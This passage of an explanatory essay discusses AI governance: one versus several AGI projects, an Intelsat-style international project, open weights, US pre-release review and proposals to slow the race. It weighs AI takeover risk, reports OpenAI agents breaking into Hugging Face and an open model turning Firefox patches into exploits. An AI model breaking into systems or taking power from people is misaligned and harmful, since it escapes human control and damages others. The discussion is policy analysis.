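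Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose three projects have equally capable models. In a given year, two of them each have a 5 per cent chance of having their weights stolen, and the third has a 30 per cent chance. The chance of at least one theft is then 37 per cent. If the government forced the weakest project to match the others, this would fall to 14 per cent. Strict security rules would bring most of the benefit of merging, but a single project with a 5 per cent chance would still be safer. It would lose that advantage if spies focused on it so heavily that its chance rose to 14 per cent.

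Each extra project is also another chance for someone to build a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. If the projects all use similar training methods, they will tend to fail together, so extra projects add less risk. Several projects could be safer than one if aligned AI can stop misaligned AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly. Such defences would help little if one failure did irreparable damage before anyone could respond.

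The answer also depends on how likely an AI is to take power from people, because if it did, who owned it would matter much less. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent. Suppose centralising would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but add 4 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 8 per cent, centralising lowers it by only 2 points, which is less than the 4 it adds to the risk of dictatorship, so it is a mistake. If the takeover risk is 40 per cent, centralising lowers it by 10 points and is worth the added danger.

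Critics also say that comparing one project with several on the same date is misleading, because the danger depends on how capable the AI is. If pooling chips brought dangerous AI a year earlier, society would have a year less to prepare. If a merger slowed research instead, society would have more time.

Some designs combine the two arrangements. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central project could do only safety testing and pretraining, the costly first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. It would own the most powerful systems but would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but each would need approval from one central body before training a much more capable model. That body would not own the models.

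### An international project

A project run jointly by several governments might reduce the danger of one country ruling the others. OpenAI raised the idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), along with the alternative of an agreed limit on how fast AI could improve each year.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes in detail a single project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that matter to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Other countries, including China, could join later. Those that stayed out but kept to the rules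 would still receive a share of the profits.

Forethought sees two main advantages. A monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time, and no single country would control superintelligence. Suppose each founding country has an independent 10 per cent chance of having a would-be autocrat in charge at the crucial moment. If one country controlled the project, the risk of misuse would be 10 per cent. If misuse required the agreement of six of the nine founders, the risk would be less than 1 in 10,000. In practice the countries' risks are not independent, because the same political movement can win elections in several of them, but requiring many leaders' consent would still reduce the risk.

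The proposed voting rules provide only some of this protection. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Other countries and private investors could hold the rest, but private investors would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. By Caulier and Dumont's method, the effective number of decision-makers for these decisions would be 1. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need the support of two-thirds of the founders and two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block these decisions but couldn't make them alone.

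The founders would also have physical checks on the project. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and all of them would have switches that could shut down the data centres. As with Deudney's shared launch codes, a founder could stop the project but couldn't take it over. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and suggests instead letting each founder destroy only its own share of the chips.

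The United States might join because it needs other countries' equipment and talent. The Netherlands, for instance, could threaten to withhold the machines that chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. Such threats seem unlikely now, but Forethought thinks governments might make them if they believed AGI was close and another country was about to dominate them.

Forethought tentatively favours an international project over the realistic alternatives. But it worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the lack of any close precedent, and thinks well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. It has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people intend. An international project would not necessarily end the race either, because it would still have a powerful rival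 if China refused to join.

### Should developers publish the weights?

Publishing a model's weights spreads control much further than an international project would. Users can adapt open models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, but they can also remove the safeguards. A developer that discovers a danger after publishing can't recall the copies.

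Open models can help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defense, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this claim overstated. He argues that criminals can change tactics in a week, while hospitals need longer to adapt.

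An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 supports his point about speed. The developers of the web browser Firefox often publish a repair to its code before users receive the update, so anyone who reads the repair can work out the flaw. The open model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. Faster updates would reduce this danger, but they would also leave less time to notice a faulty update, such as the one CrowdStrike sent its customers.

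Because open models lag behind closed ones, the developer of a closed model that can find a new kind of flaw can let defenders use it first. They may then have about six months before an open model can do the same, though this helps only if they use the time to make repairs. Six months is plenty for a browser that updates itself every month, but not for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

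If every model stayed closed, a few companies could decide what everyone else may do with AI. Publishing weaker models reduces this power without releasing the most dangerous ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best models from at most a year earlier, so people can gain considerable independence from these companies by using models that are no longer at the frontier. Whether publishing such models is safe depends on how capable they are, and their capability rises every year.

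American law may make open models hard to restrict. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to restrict them. One difficulty is that courts might treat model weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but thinks any licensing system should include free speech protections.

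### Government control over releases

The American government has left the developers separate but gained influence over when they release models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a voluntary framework for companies to share their most advanced models before release. The order ruled out compulsory licences, and Just Security points out that it didn't invoke any law that would have allowed them.

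The order against Anthropic came ten days later. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it waited for officials' approval before a wider launch. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but have refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

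The stated aim is to find security risks before criminals can exploit them, but officials have gained a power over every leading developer that neither Congress nor the public can easily examine. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that officials must disclose and courts can review. Such a law would still let the government restrict the companies, but would divide that power among several branches.

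Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework does not cover open models. It relies on developers' cooperation, which Chinese companies have little reason to give. Strict control of American closed models could therefore push some customers towards Chinese open models, which American officials cannot switch off.

Another American policy is to limit China's computing power. The Atlantic Council notes that the Commerce Department, which used export controls to shut off Fable 5, also uses them to restrict China's supply of semiconductors. Amodei supports controls on chip exports and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

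Export controls on China probably also affect people elsewhere. Because Chinese companies such as Z.ai publish some of the strongest open models, slowing them would leave everyone who relies on open models further behind and give American closed developers more control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can reduce these models' risks only if they target the right chokepoints. Chip controls can slow the development of new open models but can't withdraw those already released. They may eventually distribute control more widely if China responds by making more of its own chips.

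### Proposals to slow down

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for slowing the AI race while keeping competing projects separate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued in September that AI was improving too quickly for precautions to keep up. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, to January, to improve their security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

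Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside audits, independent evaluators inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself and slower development of frontier AI. He thinks individual states should be free to impose stricter rules in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic's delay is self-imposed, so Anthropic keeps control. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. Because false statements to investors can bring legal penalties, the delay is more likely to be real, but the announcement was also less new than it appeared.

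If a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay shortens its lead by about a third. A law that delayed every company equally would leave the lead unchanged, so a cautious company has good reason to want one. Such a law would also move some control from companies to whoever judges their compliance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports audits but asks who will carry them out and whether failing one will have consequences. He also complains that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

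OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but developers would have to prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, and at one in two it would be 2. OpenAI would also use other tests, because a developer might stay within a limit on perplexity while making its AI more powerful in other ways, such as by giving it better tools.

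OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed, not just one. A limit could help, because other companies could catch up while the leader waited at the threshold. However, if the required safeguards were very expensive, only the richest companies might ever pass the threshold. The body that set the limits would also have great power over all the companies, and OpenAI leaves open who that should be.

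Neither company can slow AI development worldwide by itself. Romero reports that Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The American and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't oblige either to slow down.
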